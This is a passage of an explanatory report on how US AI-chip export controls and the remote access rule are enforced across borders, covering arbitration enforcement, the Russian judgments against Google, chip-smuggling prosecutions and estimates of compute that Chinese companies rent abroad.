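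Malaysia is the next choice because the provider's 800 chips are there. A Malaysian court can enforce the award under the Arbitration Act 2005 and order a sale of the provider's property. If used B200s sold for $30,000 each, the customer would need the proceeds of 46. But selling the chips to a new owner in Malaysia is a "transfer (in-country)" under American export rules, so it would probably need a BIS licence. The customer could not take the chips itself without a licence either, because the rules also require one to supply them to a restricted-country company.

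The customer cannot collect on the award in China if the provider has no assets there. If the provider owned the $50 million data centre in Shanghai, the customer would have two years to apply to a Chinese court to enforce the award. A lower court that wants to refuse a foreign award must first get approval from the courts above it, ending with the Supreme People's Court, which makes refusals less common.

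China matters more when the provider is collecting unpaid rent from the Chinese parent under a guarantee. The parent might ask a Chinese court to refuse to enforce the award on public-policy grounds. That argument would be weak if the award covered only rent for chips the customer had used. It would be stronger if the arbitrators had decided that American export controls justified withholding some of the chips, since China has laws against such controls.

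### The Russian judgments against Google

A party that dislikes the agreed tribunal may sue at home and then try to collect abroad. Several Russian broadcasters have done this to Google. One of them, Tsargrad, lost its Google account and YouTube channel in July 2020 because a sanctioned businessman, Konstantin Malofeyev, indirectly owned most of the company. Its advertising contract gave the English courts exclusive jurisdiction, but Tsargrad sued in Moscow under a new law that lets sanctioned Russians take their disputes to Russian courts.

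The Moscow court ordered Google to restore the account and set a penalty of 100,000 roubles for each day of delay, doubling every week. By the 21st week, the charge would have been about 105 billion roubles a day (100,000 × 2²⁰). An appeal court capped the total at one billion roubles for the first nine months, with no limit after that. According to *Google LLC & Anor v NAO Tsargard Media & Ors* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), Russian bailiffs seized more than £50 million from Google's Russian subsidiary, which became insolvent.

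From late 2023, the Russian organisations Tsargrad, TV-Novosti and NFPT asked courts in nine countries, including Turkey, South Africa, Spain and Vietnam, to enforce their judgments. Courts in Hungary, Spain and Kyrgyzstan dismissed some of the early applications, though NFPT could appeal or try again.

In January 2025, Mr Justice Henshaw ordered the three organisations to stop enforcing the judgments outside Russia. His order applied to the organisations themselves, which had broken their promise to bring their disputes to England. He did not claim any power over the foreign courts. He rejected the organisations' argument that Google had accepted the Russian courts' authority by defending itself there, because Google had objected to those courts' jurisdiction throughout.

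The order had limited effect. The organisations had paused several cases after an interim order in 2024, but by September 2025 proceedings were still active in seven countries. In *Google LLC & Ors v Nao Tsargrad Media & Ors* (2025), Mrs Justice Dias of the High Court of England and Wales called the breach "flagrant and contumacious". She ruled that the organisations could not take further part in assessing Google's damages unless they complied. An English court has little power over a company that has no assets in England and no intention of going there. Still, she thought it might help foreign judges to know that the organisations had obtained the Russian judgments in breach of contract.

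The liquidator of Google's Russian subsidiary has had more success with separate claims against the rest of the group. One is for about 10 billion roubles in dividends and related tax from 2021. A South African court declared the judgment on that claim enforceable in October 2025, according to the Russian magazine Inc. The Insider's *Belgian court freezes 115 million euros in Google Belgium assets* reported that a Belgian court provisionally froze €115 million of Google's assets in June 2026. A French freeze of about €110 million began in December 2025, but Google got a Paris court to lift it in November 2026.

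On 25 November the liquidator obtained a new provisional seizure in France, for €1.9 billion. Boursorama's *Litige entre Google et sa filiale russe* explains that the seizure secures another Russian judgment, for €1.12 billion plus interest, over how the group shared its advertising revenue. The liquidator will receive the money only if a French court enforces the judgment. Journal du Net's *1,9 milliard d'euros d'avoirs de Google France gelés dans une nouvelle procédure* reports that Google has also appealed to Russia's Supreme Court.

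Google may be able to use new EU rules against the claim. *EU's 21st Russia Sanctions Package* (Burrell, Healy and colleagues, 2026) explains that since July 2026 EU courts must refuse to enforce any Russian judgment holding an EU company liable over a contract affected by sanctions. These courts can also order a claimant to stop enforcing a Russian judgment anywhere in the world. If the claimant disobeys, it must pay the EU company a penalty in proportion to the possible loss. Google's Irish subsidiary is an EU company, but the liquidator presents the case as an ordinary insolvency claim about payments from 2018 to 2022. The French court may therefore have to decide whether sanctions affected those payments.

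Courts outside Europe don't always help Russian claimants either. The Bombay High Court refused to freeze an Italian contractor's Indian assets for the fertiliser group EuroChem, which had won 171 billion roubles in Moscow despite an agreement to arbitrate in London. This account comes from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Global South Refuses to Enforce moscow Court Rulings* (2026), which is not a neutral source and does not mention the South African decision.

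The provider in Johor could face a problem like Google's with the broadcasters if the customer's parent sued it in China, although few compute providers have assets in as many countries as Google. The provider has no assets in China, so it would lose money only if a court in Singapore or Malaysia enforced the Chinese judgment. Those courts would usually ask whether the provider had been present in China or had accepted the Chinese court's authority. If the provider appeared in Shanghai, it should therefore object to jurisdiction from the start, as Google did in Moscow. However, it might not get an order like Mr Justice Henshaw's, because the parent never signed the arbitration agreement.

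### Taking security in advance

Both sides can avoid many of these problems by arranging security in advance. The customer's main risk is losing its advance payment, so it could require the provider to have its bank issue a standby letter of credit. The bank would then pay when the customer presented the agreed documents, without waiting for an arbitration. The amount could start at $7,884,000 and fall by $657,000 a month as the provider supplies the compute. If the service stopped after four months, the customer could claim $5,256,000 from the bank.

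If the bank charged 1.5 percent of the opening amount for the letter of credit, the first year would cost $118,260, which the provider would probably try to add to the rent. Letters of credit can also fail when sanctions apply to the bank, as UniCredit's aircraft-lease case showed. The American chip controls are less likely to cause this problem, because a refund to the customer does not supply it with chips. The parties should still choose a bank that could pay in another currency if a dollar payment became impossible.

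With escrow, an independent agent holds the customer's money and releases it to the provider month by month. This protects the customer if the provider becomes insolvent, but the provider can no longer spend the whole advance on servers. The agreement has to tell the agent what to do during a suspension. If the agent may release money only when both sides agree, the provider could block a refund, and the customer would still need an award.

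After the first year the provider needs protection too, and a guarantee from the customer's parent would let it claim against a company with money. Rusal's guarantee gave OWH such a claim, and OWH's original debtor was in liquidation by the time the English court ruled. The guarantee should contain the same arbitration clause as the rental contract, so that one tribunal can hear both claims. A Chinese parent may have to register the guarantee with the foreign-exchange authorities. The provider should ask for proof of this, since a missing registration can delay payment out of China.

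A guarantee from a parent with assets only in China leaves the provider dependent on Chinese courts. A deposit of three months' rent ($1,971,000) held in Singapore would cover less, but the provider could collect it much faster.

### Claims against a government

If a government causes the loss and neither company has broken the contract, a foreign investor may be able to claim under an investment treaty. In these treaties, states promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to pay compensation if they expropriate an investment. Many let the investor take the state to arbitration directly.

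WilmerHale's *Data Centers in Dispute* identifies two likely kinds of claim over data centres. A state might approve a project and later revoke its permits, as Chile partly did with one data centre, or it might attract investors with tax breaks and then withdraw them. Spain faced more than fifty treaty claims after it cut renewable energy subsidies, and several tribunals held that it had frustrated investors' legitimate expectations. No tribunal appears to have decided a treaty case about rented compute.

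The provider in the running example is a Singapore company with a data centre in Malaysia, and both countries belong to regional investment treaties. If Malaysia had promised the provider ten years of operation and then closed the site without compensation, the provider could have a good claim. A general rule limiting the supply of chips to certain customers would be harder to challenge, especially if Malaysia relied on a treaty exception for national security.

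The provider probably has no treaty claim against the United States over the remote access rule, because investment treaties normally protect only investments in the territory of the state that took the measure, and the provider's chips are in Malaysia. The customer would have trouble bringing a claim even against Malaysia, because it owns no servers there. It would have to argue that a three-year right to use someone else's chips is an investment, and tribunals often find that these treaties don't cover ordinary commercial contracts.

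Collecting from a state can take many years because most countries' courts protect embassies, military property and central-bank reserves from seizure. The former majority shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos won treaty awards against Russia in 2014. *Yukos arbitration award against Russia* (4 Stone Buildings, 2026) reports that an English court allowed them to enforce the awards only in 2026. By then the total, with interest, was more than $66 billion. The shareholders still have to find Russian assets that the courts will let them take.

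## How states enforce their rules abroad

A treaty lets a customer that wins an arbitration ask courts in most countries to enforce the award. No comparable treaty covers regulators' fines, and courts generally refuse to collect another state's penalties. If BIS fined the provider in Johor for supplying the last 31 chips without a licence, a judge in Singapore or Malaysia would almost certainly not make the provider pay. BIS would have to use whatever power it has inside the United States or persuade another government to act.

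### The limits of a state's power abroad

International law gives states fairly wide freedom to make rules about conduct in other countries. A state can regulate its own citizens anywhere, and can often regulate foreigners whose acts cause harm on its territory or threaten its security. Governments disagree about whether a chip's American origin is enough to let the United States regulate what foreigners do with it abroad.

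States have much less freedom to enforce their rules abroad than to make them. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule or agreement that permits it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can claim authority over servers in Johor, but its agents cannot enter the building, copy the logs or take the servers unless Malaysia agrees.

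US agents can do far more at home than abroad. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, bought Nvidia chips through his Houston company, Hao Global, and sent them to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports on 10 October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips.

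The Wire China describes how BIS broke up the network. Hsu had told his supplier, Lenovo, that one order was for an American customer and another for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta in February 2025, so the smugglers switched to warehouses around New York, where workers covered Nvidia's labels with the invented brand name "SANDKYAN". After a tip-off, BIS sent an undercover agent to a New Jersey warehouse and removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled account. BIS agents were waiting when the smugglers arrived with three lorries to collect the chips.

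BIS could not have run that operation in Shenzhen, and in Singapore it would have needed the government's permission. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing set for 18 February 2026. On the day the Justice Department announced the case, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, but a later policy change does not excuse an earlier unlicensed export.

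### What a breach can cost

Someone who wilfully breaks American export controls can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. Prosecutors often add charges of smuggling or fraud. A court can also fine a company up to twice what it gained from the offence, which was the maximum fine Hao Global faced.

BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company meant to break the law. The maximum fine for each violation is a fixed amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The government adjusts the fixed amount for inflation and set it at $374,474 in January 2025.

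Suppose BIS treats the supply of the last 31 chips in Johor as one transaction and values each chip at $30,000:

31 × $30,000 × 2 = $1,860,000.

The largest civil fine for supplying those chips would be nearly three times the customer's damages of $656,270 for not receiving them. But the provider has no American assets for BIS to seize, and it would lose little by ignoring the fine if it never needed American goods again.

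Most technology companies need American suppliers, so foreign companies often pay US penalties. In April 2018 BIS banned American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken an earlier settlement over exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. To have the ban lifted, it paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

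The United States has recently increased enforcement. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice Departments said that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce said its export-control fines were 18 times their level under the previous administration. That comparison covers all export controls, not just those on chips, and one very large settlement could account for much of the increase.

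### Blacklists and letters

BIS usually refuses to license supplies of American items to companies on the Entity List, its main blacklist. It can list a company without charging it with a crime or giving it a hearing beforehand. Although the list restricts suppliers, the listed company suffers most of the harm.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). A joint statement a week earlier had announced no charges against the company. Blacklisting makes it much harder for a company to get new servers, spare parts and software updates, but it doesn't switch off the chips the company already has.

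BIS can also act through a single supplier by sending it an "is informed" letter. It used one in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models, and it could use another to stop a server manufacturer in California from shipping to one operator in Johor. The operator might not learn of the letter until its order failed to arrive. A similar letter to the operator would have less effect, because BIS could punish the operator mainly by cutting off its American supplies.

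Diplomacy affects when BIS uses these powers. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until late 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of acting too late. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

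### Inspections and the Super Micro case

BIS officers carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers to see whether exported chips are where they should be. They need the host government's permission to do this. Under a policy BIS announced in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the company onto its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS starts moving it to the Entity List. A government that blocks checks may therefore cause the company to lose suppliers.

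Inspectors can also be fooled, as American prosecutors allege happened in the largest chip-smuggling case so far. In March 2026 they charged three men associated with Super Micro, a California server manufacturer: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a Taiwan sales manager, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming that it would use them itself, and that a shipping firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

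The $2.5 billion covers everything Company-1 bought. Prosecutors have not said how much of that reached China in total, but they allege that at least $510 million of servers did between late April and mid-May 2025.

The group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers that looked real but did not work, to satisfy Super Micro's own auditors. A security camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun lied to the Commerce officer.

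An inspector could catch this trick by choosing ten servers at random and asking the operator to turn them on. This kind of test would not detect a breach of the remote access rule, because a server rented to a prohibited customer works like any other.

### Getting defendants into court

An American court usually cannot try a defendant who is outside the United States. Police arrested Liaw and Sun in California. Chang, who lives in Taiwan, had still not appeared in court by October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

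Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. His plea does not establish anyone else's guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and his trial was due to start on 2 November. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

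The companies at the other end of the alleged route are not defendants either. In May, unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) identified Company-1 as a Bangkok firm and Alibaba as one of several final customers. The Bangkok cloud company SiamAI replied that it had not exported AI servers to China and that it complied with American rules (Setboonsarng, 2026, *Thailand's SiamAI Denies Exporting US AI Servers to China*). Alibaba also denied the allegation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

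If a defendant is abroad, prosecutors can ask for extradition. The United States has no extradition treaty with China or Taiwan. It has treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but countries normally extradite people only for conduct that would also be a crime under their own law.

When extradition requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, prosecutors can sometimes meet that condition by charging fraud. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request. Canada did not have the same sanctions on Iran as the United States, but a judge let the extradition case continue in 2020 because prosecutors accused Meng of lying to a bank, and fraud is a crime in Canada. She reached an agreement with American prosecutors in September 2021 and flew home, and she never stood trial.

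The managers of the provider in Johor therefore have more to fear from lying than from the rental itself. Singapore would have little reason to extradite them for openly supplying the last 31 chips, because that does not appear to be a crime there. But if they falsely told a Californian manufacturer that all their tenants were Japanese, an American fraud charge would be much easier to match with a Singaporean one. They would also have to be careful about where they travelled.

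### What host states prosecute under their own laws

A government can send police into a data centre that holds the chips, if it is in its own country, without asking anyone's permission. But it will normally do so only if someone has broken that country's law.

Taiwan has its own licensing system for strategic technology exports. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting servers containing B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held the usual eight chips, the 74 contained 592 B300s totaling about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the remote access threshold.

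Taiwanese prosecutors asked for the maximum five-year sentence for four defendants, including an Nvidia manager accused of approving the chips' release. The courts have not yet ruled on the charges. Because Taiwan brought the case itself, it did not need to extradite anyone to the United States.

In *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But the government expects companies in Singapore to take those controls into account, and it prosecutes people who use fraud to get around them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud by false representation, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the machines.

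That month, Singapore's police and customs also began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies that had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police suspected that someone had then moved the servers to another country, which would make the destination declared in Singapore false. A buyer that truthfully declared China as the destination would not have committed this offence, but probably could not have bought the servers.

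Singapore has so far charged nobody at Megaspeed. In February 2026 its police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, the company's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. They still gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* also reports that the investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, though none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

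Malaysia is also investigating, because chips shipped there may have been re-exported. Under its Strategic Trade Act, companies must notify the government at least 30 days before exporting high-performance American AI chips or moving them through the country. Malaysia can therefore prosecute someone who secretly flies servers from Johor to Shenzhen, but it apparently cannot prosecute a Chinese company that rents the same servers and leaves them in Johor.

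Host states can help the United States much more with smuggled hardware than with remote access. A smuggler usually has to lie on a form or export something without permission, and either may break local law. But a cloud company may rent out too many chips under a truthful contract, without filing a customs form.

Two countries investigating the same company may share little information. The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore's government first learned of America's interest on 24 June 2025, when BIS came to carry out a check. According to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*, Singapore has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help since September 2025 and received little. Singapore also accused Super Micro of limited cooperation. Super Micro said it had responded to every request and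 had never had Megaspeed as a customer.

### Proving who used the chips

To enforce limits on remote access, investigators need records of digital use. Different records answer different questions:

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip allocation | How many chips an account could use, and when | What the customer did with them |
| Login log | Which account connected, when and from what internet address | Who was typing, and whether a VPN hid their location |
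| Billing record | Who paid, and from which bank | Whether the payer used the chips or paid for someone else |
| Support request | Names, email addresses and technical problems | Who employs the person asking |
| Power reading | Whether the servers were busy | Which customer was using them |

Allocation records are the most useful records for counting total processing performance (TPP), because the US threshold depends on how much compute a customer can access. They don't show who owns the customer, so investigators also need company registers and contracts.

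Suppose an Indonesian games company rents 400 B200s in Johor. Its staff appear to log in from Singapore through a VPN, and a company in Hong Kong pays the bills. The Hong Kong company may be the real user, which would put the rental over the threshold, or it may be an investor paying on the games company's behalf. Support requests from engineers at a Shenzhen AI developer would make the first explanation much more likely. BIS might then have enough for a civil fine, but a criminal jury would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that the supplier knew.

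An AI model provider can often see more than a chip provider does, because it receives the customer's prompts. A company that rents out whole servers normally has no reason to look inside them, and a colocation operator may have only power readings and door records.

If the provider has these records and wants to cooperate, it can hand them over as far as its confidentiality agreements and privacy law allow. If it refuses, investigators have to find a court with power over someone who holds the data.

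Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, the United States can often make cloud and communications companies under its jurisdiction produce data they control, wherever they store it. Congress passed the Act after Microsoft refused to hand over a customer's emails stored in Dublin. Investigators still need the right legal order, usually a judge's warrant if they want the content of messages or files.

The provider in Johor is a Singapore company with no American office, so an American warrant would be hard to enforce against it. But if it kept its login and billing records with an American cloud company, prosecutors could demand them from that company, even if the records were stored in Singapore. The cloud company could ask the judge to consider any conflict with foreign law. If the provider had encrypted the records and kept the key, the cloud company might be unable to produce readable copies.

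Otherwise, the Justice Department would have to use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to collect evidence for a criminal case. Malaysia and the United States have had such a treaty since 2009. The Malaysian authorities could get an order from their own court and send the logs to Washington, but the process often takes months, and some companies delete logs after 90 days, so investigators usually start by asking the other government to have the data preserved.

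Malaysia can refuse a foreign request for evidence if the conduct would not be a crime under its own law. Smuggling servers out of Johor would probably be a crime there, but an openly agreed rental of 364 chips might not be. Evidence in China is even harder to get, because the Data Security Law forbids companies there from giving stored data to foreign courts or police without official approval.

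The EU has made cross-border data requests much faster for its members. Under its e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, an authority in one member state can order data directly from a service provider's office or representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and can face fines of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. Authorities can generally order content and most traffic data only for offences with a maximum prison sentence of at least three years. The rules cover many cloud services that store customers' data, including those of companies based outside the EU.

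If prosecutors in Frankfurt suspected a German firm of renting chips for a sanctioned Russian company, they could order a cloud company in Dublin to hand over the records without first asking an Irish court. American investigators cannot issue such orders. The orders also would not help European prosecutors enforce the remote access rule, because breaking that rule is not a crime in the EU.

### When suppliers stop selling

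Chip and server manufacturers can cut off a customer without proving anything in court. In May 2025, Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list, 17 months before the US government blacklisted it. The Tom's Hardware article *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Megaspeed stopped buying Nvidia hardware by mid-2025 and abandoned plans to buy another $3.2 billion worth.

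Megaspeed later lost space for its servers too. In February 2026, Bridge Data Centres told lenders that another cloud company would take the capacity Megaspeed had reserved at a Bridge site in Malaysia. Bridge gave no reason, but it was trying to borrow billions of dollars, and lenders may not like a tenant under criminal investigation.

These decisions may have punished Megaspeed for something it didn't do. According to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*, a summary of Deutsche Welle's reporting, Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, though Nvidia had an interest in that finding because it had profited from the sales. Suppliers will often stop selling on suspicion alone, because they would rather risk losing one customer than risk prosecution for selling to a smuggler.

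Suppliers can also enforce the rules too weakly. Nvidia sells most of its chips through server manufacturers and may know little about the final buyer. Megaspeed reportedly bought its servers from Aivres, a California manufacturer. Hsu deceived Lenovo with false paperwork, and American and Taiwanese prosecutors allege that manufacturers' own employees took part in the other schemes. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that even perfect checks by Nvidia could fail if a server manufacturer's checks were flawed.

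Nvidia says it does not repair or support restricted products, and that building a data centre from smuggled chips makes no technical or economic sense. The lack of support is probably a serious obstacle for a company that wants 100,000 chips, but a university laboratory with 64 could keep a few spares and find its own engineers.

A supplier can also set stricter conditions than the law does, such as a cap on the share of a data centre's chips that Chinese-owned companies may rent. If the provider's manufacturer set the cap at 25 percent, the provider could rent such companies only 200 of its 800 B200s, although American rules would allow 333 without a licence. It would then have to break its contract for 300 chips or do without new servers. English law would give it no foreign-illegality defence, because a manufacturer's sales policy is not a law.

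## Measuring how trade moves to weaker oversight

If the customer in the running example loses its chips in Johor, it may rent others elsewhere. Venue shifting means moving a trade, or the company making it, to a jurisdiction where fewer rules apply or are enforced. No government appears to have published a count of the compute moved this way. Stanciuc reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) that in August 2026, three months before the remote access rule, BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips abroad.

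### How a trade can move

A company can place its hardware in another country. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to install 1.12 million Nvidia H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Chips for Chinese companies need a licence wherever they go, so this was the lawful route, but BIS returned all the applications without action.

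The buyer or seller can instead be a company incorporated elsewhere. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States blacklisted in November, bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. Its biggest customer and financial backer was Alibaba, according to Mozur and Satariano's *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*. On the usual reading of the rules at the time, buying chips for a data centre outside China was lawful even if its customers were Chinese. Sending the chips on to China would have been unlawful, and Megaspeed denies doing so.

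A blocked trade can also change form. A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip may rent one, and a customer that a model developer refuses may buy access from a reseller. Chinese companies usually rent capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies own and run, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*. Lawyers widely regarded such rentals as lawful until November 2026, although BIS now maintains that some have needed a licence since 2023. Reselling model access without approval generally breaks the developer's terms, not export law.

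The running example combines all of these. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia that its parent could not buy.

### The best-documented deals

In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced 32 racks of Nvidia servers to INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. The server manufacturer Aivres had sold the racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. PC Gamer says the chips reached China, but Tom's Hardware says an operator in Jakarta has them. Sending them to China without a licence would have been smuggling, while lawyers considered the rental in Jakarta completely legal.

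Each rack holds 72 chips, so INF Tech had access to about 2,300 chips, with a combined 83 million TPP. That is nearly seven times the threshold in the remote access rule. Under BIS's current interpretation, the older control might also have applied if INF Tech was the data centre's main user.

Tencent's deal with Datasection, a Japanese cloud company, was larger. Wccftech, citing the Financial Times, reports that Datasection won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one customer for much of its 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent, which dealt with Datasection through a third party. The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the arrangement as breaking no rule then in force. An AI system wrote the entry, so it is weak evidence on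 the law.

Many of the chips in this deal were not for Japan, although headlines called it a Japanese deal. According to DIGITIMES, Datasection bought 10,000 B300s for a cluster in Sydney, as well as 5,000 B200s. Australia and Japan are American allies with their own export controls. Tencent did not need a host country with lax controls because the gap was in American law.

ByteDance rents from Aolani, a cloud company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes Aolani as Singapore-based and ByteDance as its major Chinese customer. Other accounts call Aolani Malaysian. A count of chips by the owner's nationality could therefore assign the same hardware to Singapore or Malaysia, and would not show that a Chinese company uses it.

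Aivres connects several of these companies. It is an American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese technology group that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023, though Aivres itself is not listed. Trade records cited in The Indian Express' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* show that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The recipients included Aolani and Megaspeed. According to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*, the records do not establish an illegal transfer to China.

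### What the records miss

The INF Tech rental shows why it is hard to count offshore compute. Someone looking for its 2,300 chips would find different parts of the deal in different records:

| Record | What it would show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales | A sale to Aivres in California | Indosat and INF Tech |
| Trade statistics | A shipment of servers to Indonesia | INF Tech, because it received no goods |
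| Indosat's accounts | Income from business customers | Usually the customer's name and the number of chips |
| INF Tech's accounts | Spending on computing | Usually the type of chip and its location |

A change in how a company reports revenue can alter a country's apparent share of sales even if no chips move. In November 2025, Nvidia began reporting revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters instead of their billing addresses. IBTimes UK reports that the change added $7.9 billion to the 2024 billings Nvidia attributed to China. Aolani still counts as a Singapore customer under the new method, regardless of who rents its chips.

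Researchers also estimate compute from the size and power supply of data centres. ChinaTalk used data from the research group Epoch AI to count about 700,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and Batam whose tenants are probably Chinese. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so the 300 B200s in the running example count as about 680. Three Johor sites hold 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two belong to DayOne, a Singapore operator, and the third belongs to Bridge Data Centres.

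What those tenants do there is less clear. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. But a source familiar with DayOne told Mustaffa that TikTok had less than 40 percent of DayOne's bookings and used the space for ordinary processors, not AI chips. Revenue and bookings measure different things, so both figures could be right. If the source is correct about the processors, ChinaTalk's count may include capacity unrelated to advanced AI.

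Electricity records cannot reliably show how many AI chips a site has, according to an argument cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Planned capacity is even less reliable. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve power they may never use so they can lock in the price.

The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from data centre operators about their customers in China.

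### Two estimates of about a million chips

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published the most widely cited estimate in October 2026. It added up Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds. ServerNews gives the totals as 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Foreign clouds supply about 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total.

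Mint reports that the think tank put the remote access share at 24 percent for 2026, which would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The rounded forecast for 2027 implies about 32 percent. The think tank made its forecast before the remote access rule, so the 2027 figure is best read as what might have happened without the rule.

Remote access supplied 24 percent of the estimated total and smuggling another 22 percent, so almost half came from sources that are hard to observe. If the true amount of rented compute were twice the estimate and everything else stayed the same, remote access would supply 39 percent of the total.

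In ChinaTalk's model, published after the rule, remote access makes up about a fifth of China's compute and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If it includes all the rented chips, China's total would be about 6 million. The two studies therefore have similar estimates of how much compute Chinese companies rent, and differ mainly on how much other compute those companies have. In April, before it built a new model, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third, so its estimate can change a lot even if the amount of rented compute doesn't.

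King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is nearly twice the Institute for Progress's figure for all of China's compute, so it is more useful as a warning about missing data than as a plausible estimate.

An estimate based on demand offers a partial check. Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, calculated that Chinese AI services and training needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. He then assumed that only 20 percent of all chips are working at any moment:

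558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.79 million.

Corvino's total, which he reached by counting workloads, almost matched the 2.8 million that his colleague Zakaria reached by counting chips (*How Much Compute Does China Have?*). The match is weak evidence that either total is right, because Corvino's plausible range for the share of working chips, 10 to 30 percent, gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Counting workloads also can't show whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Johor.

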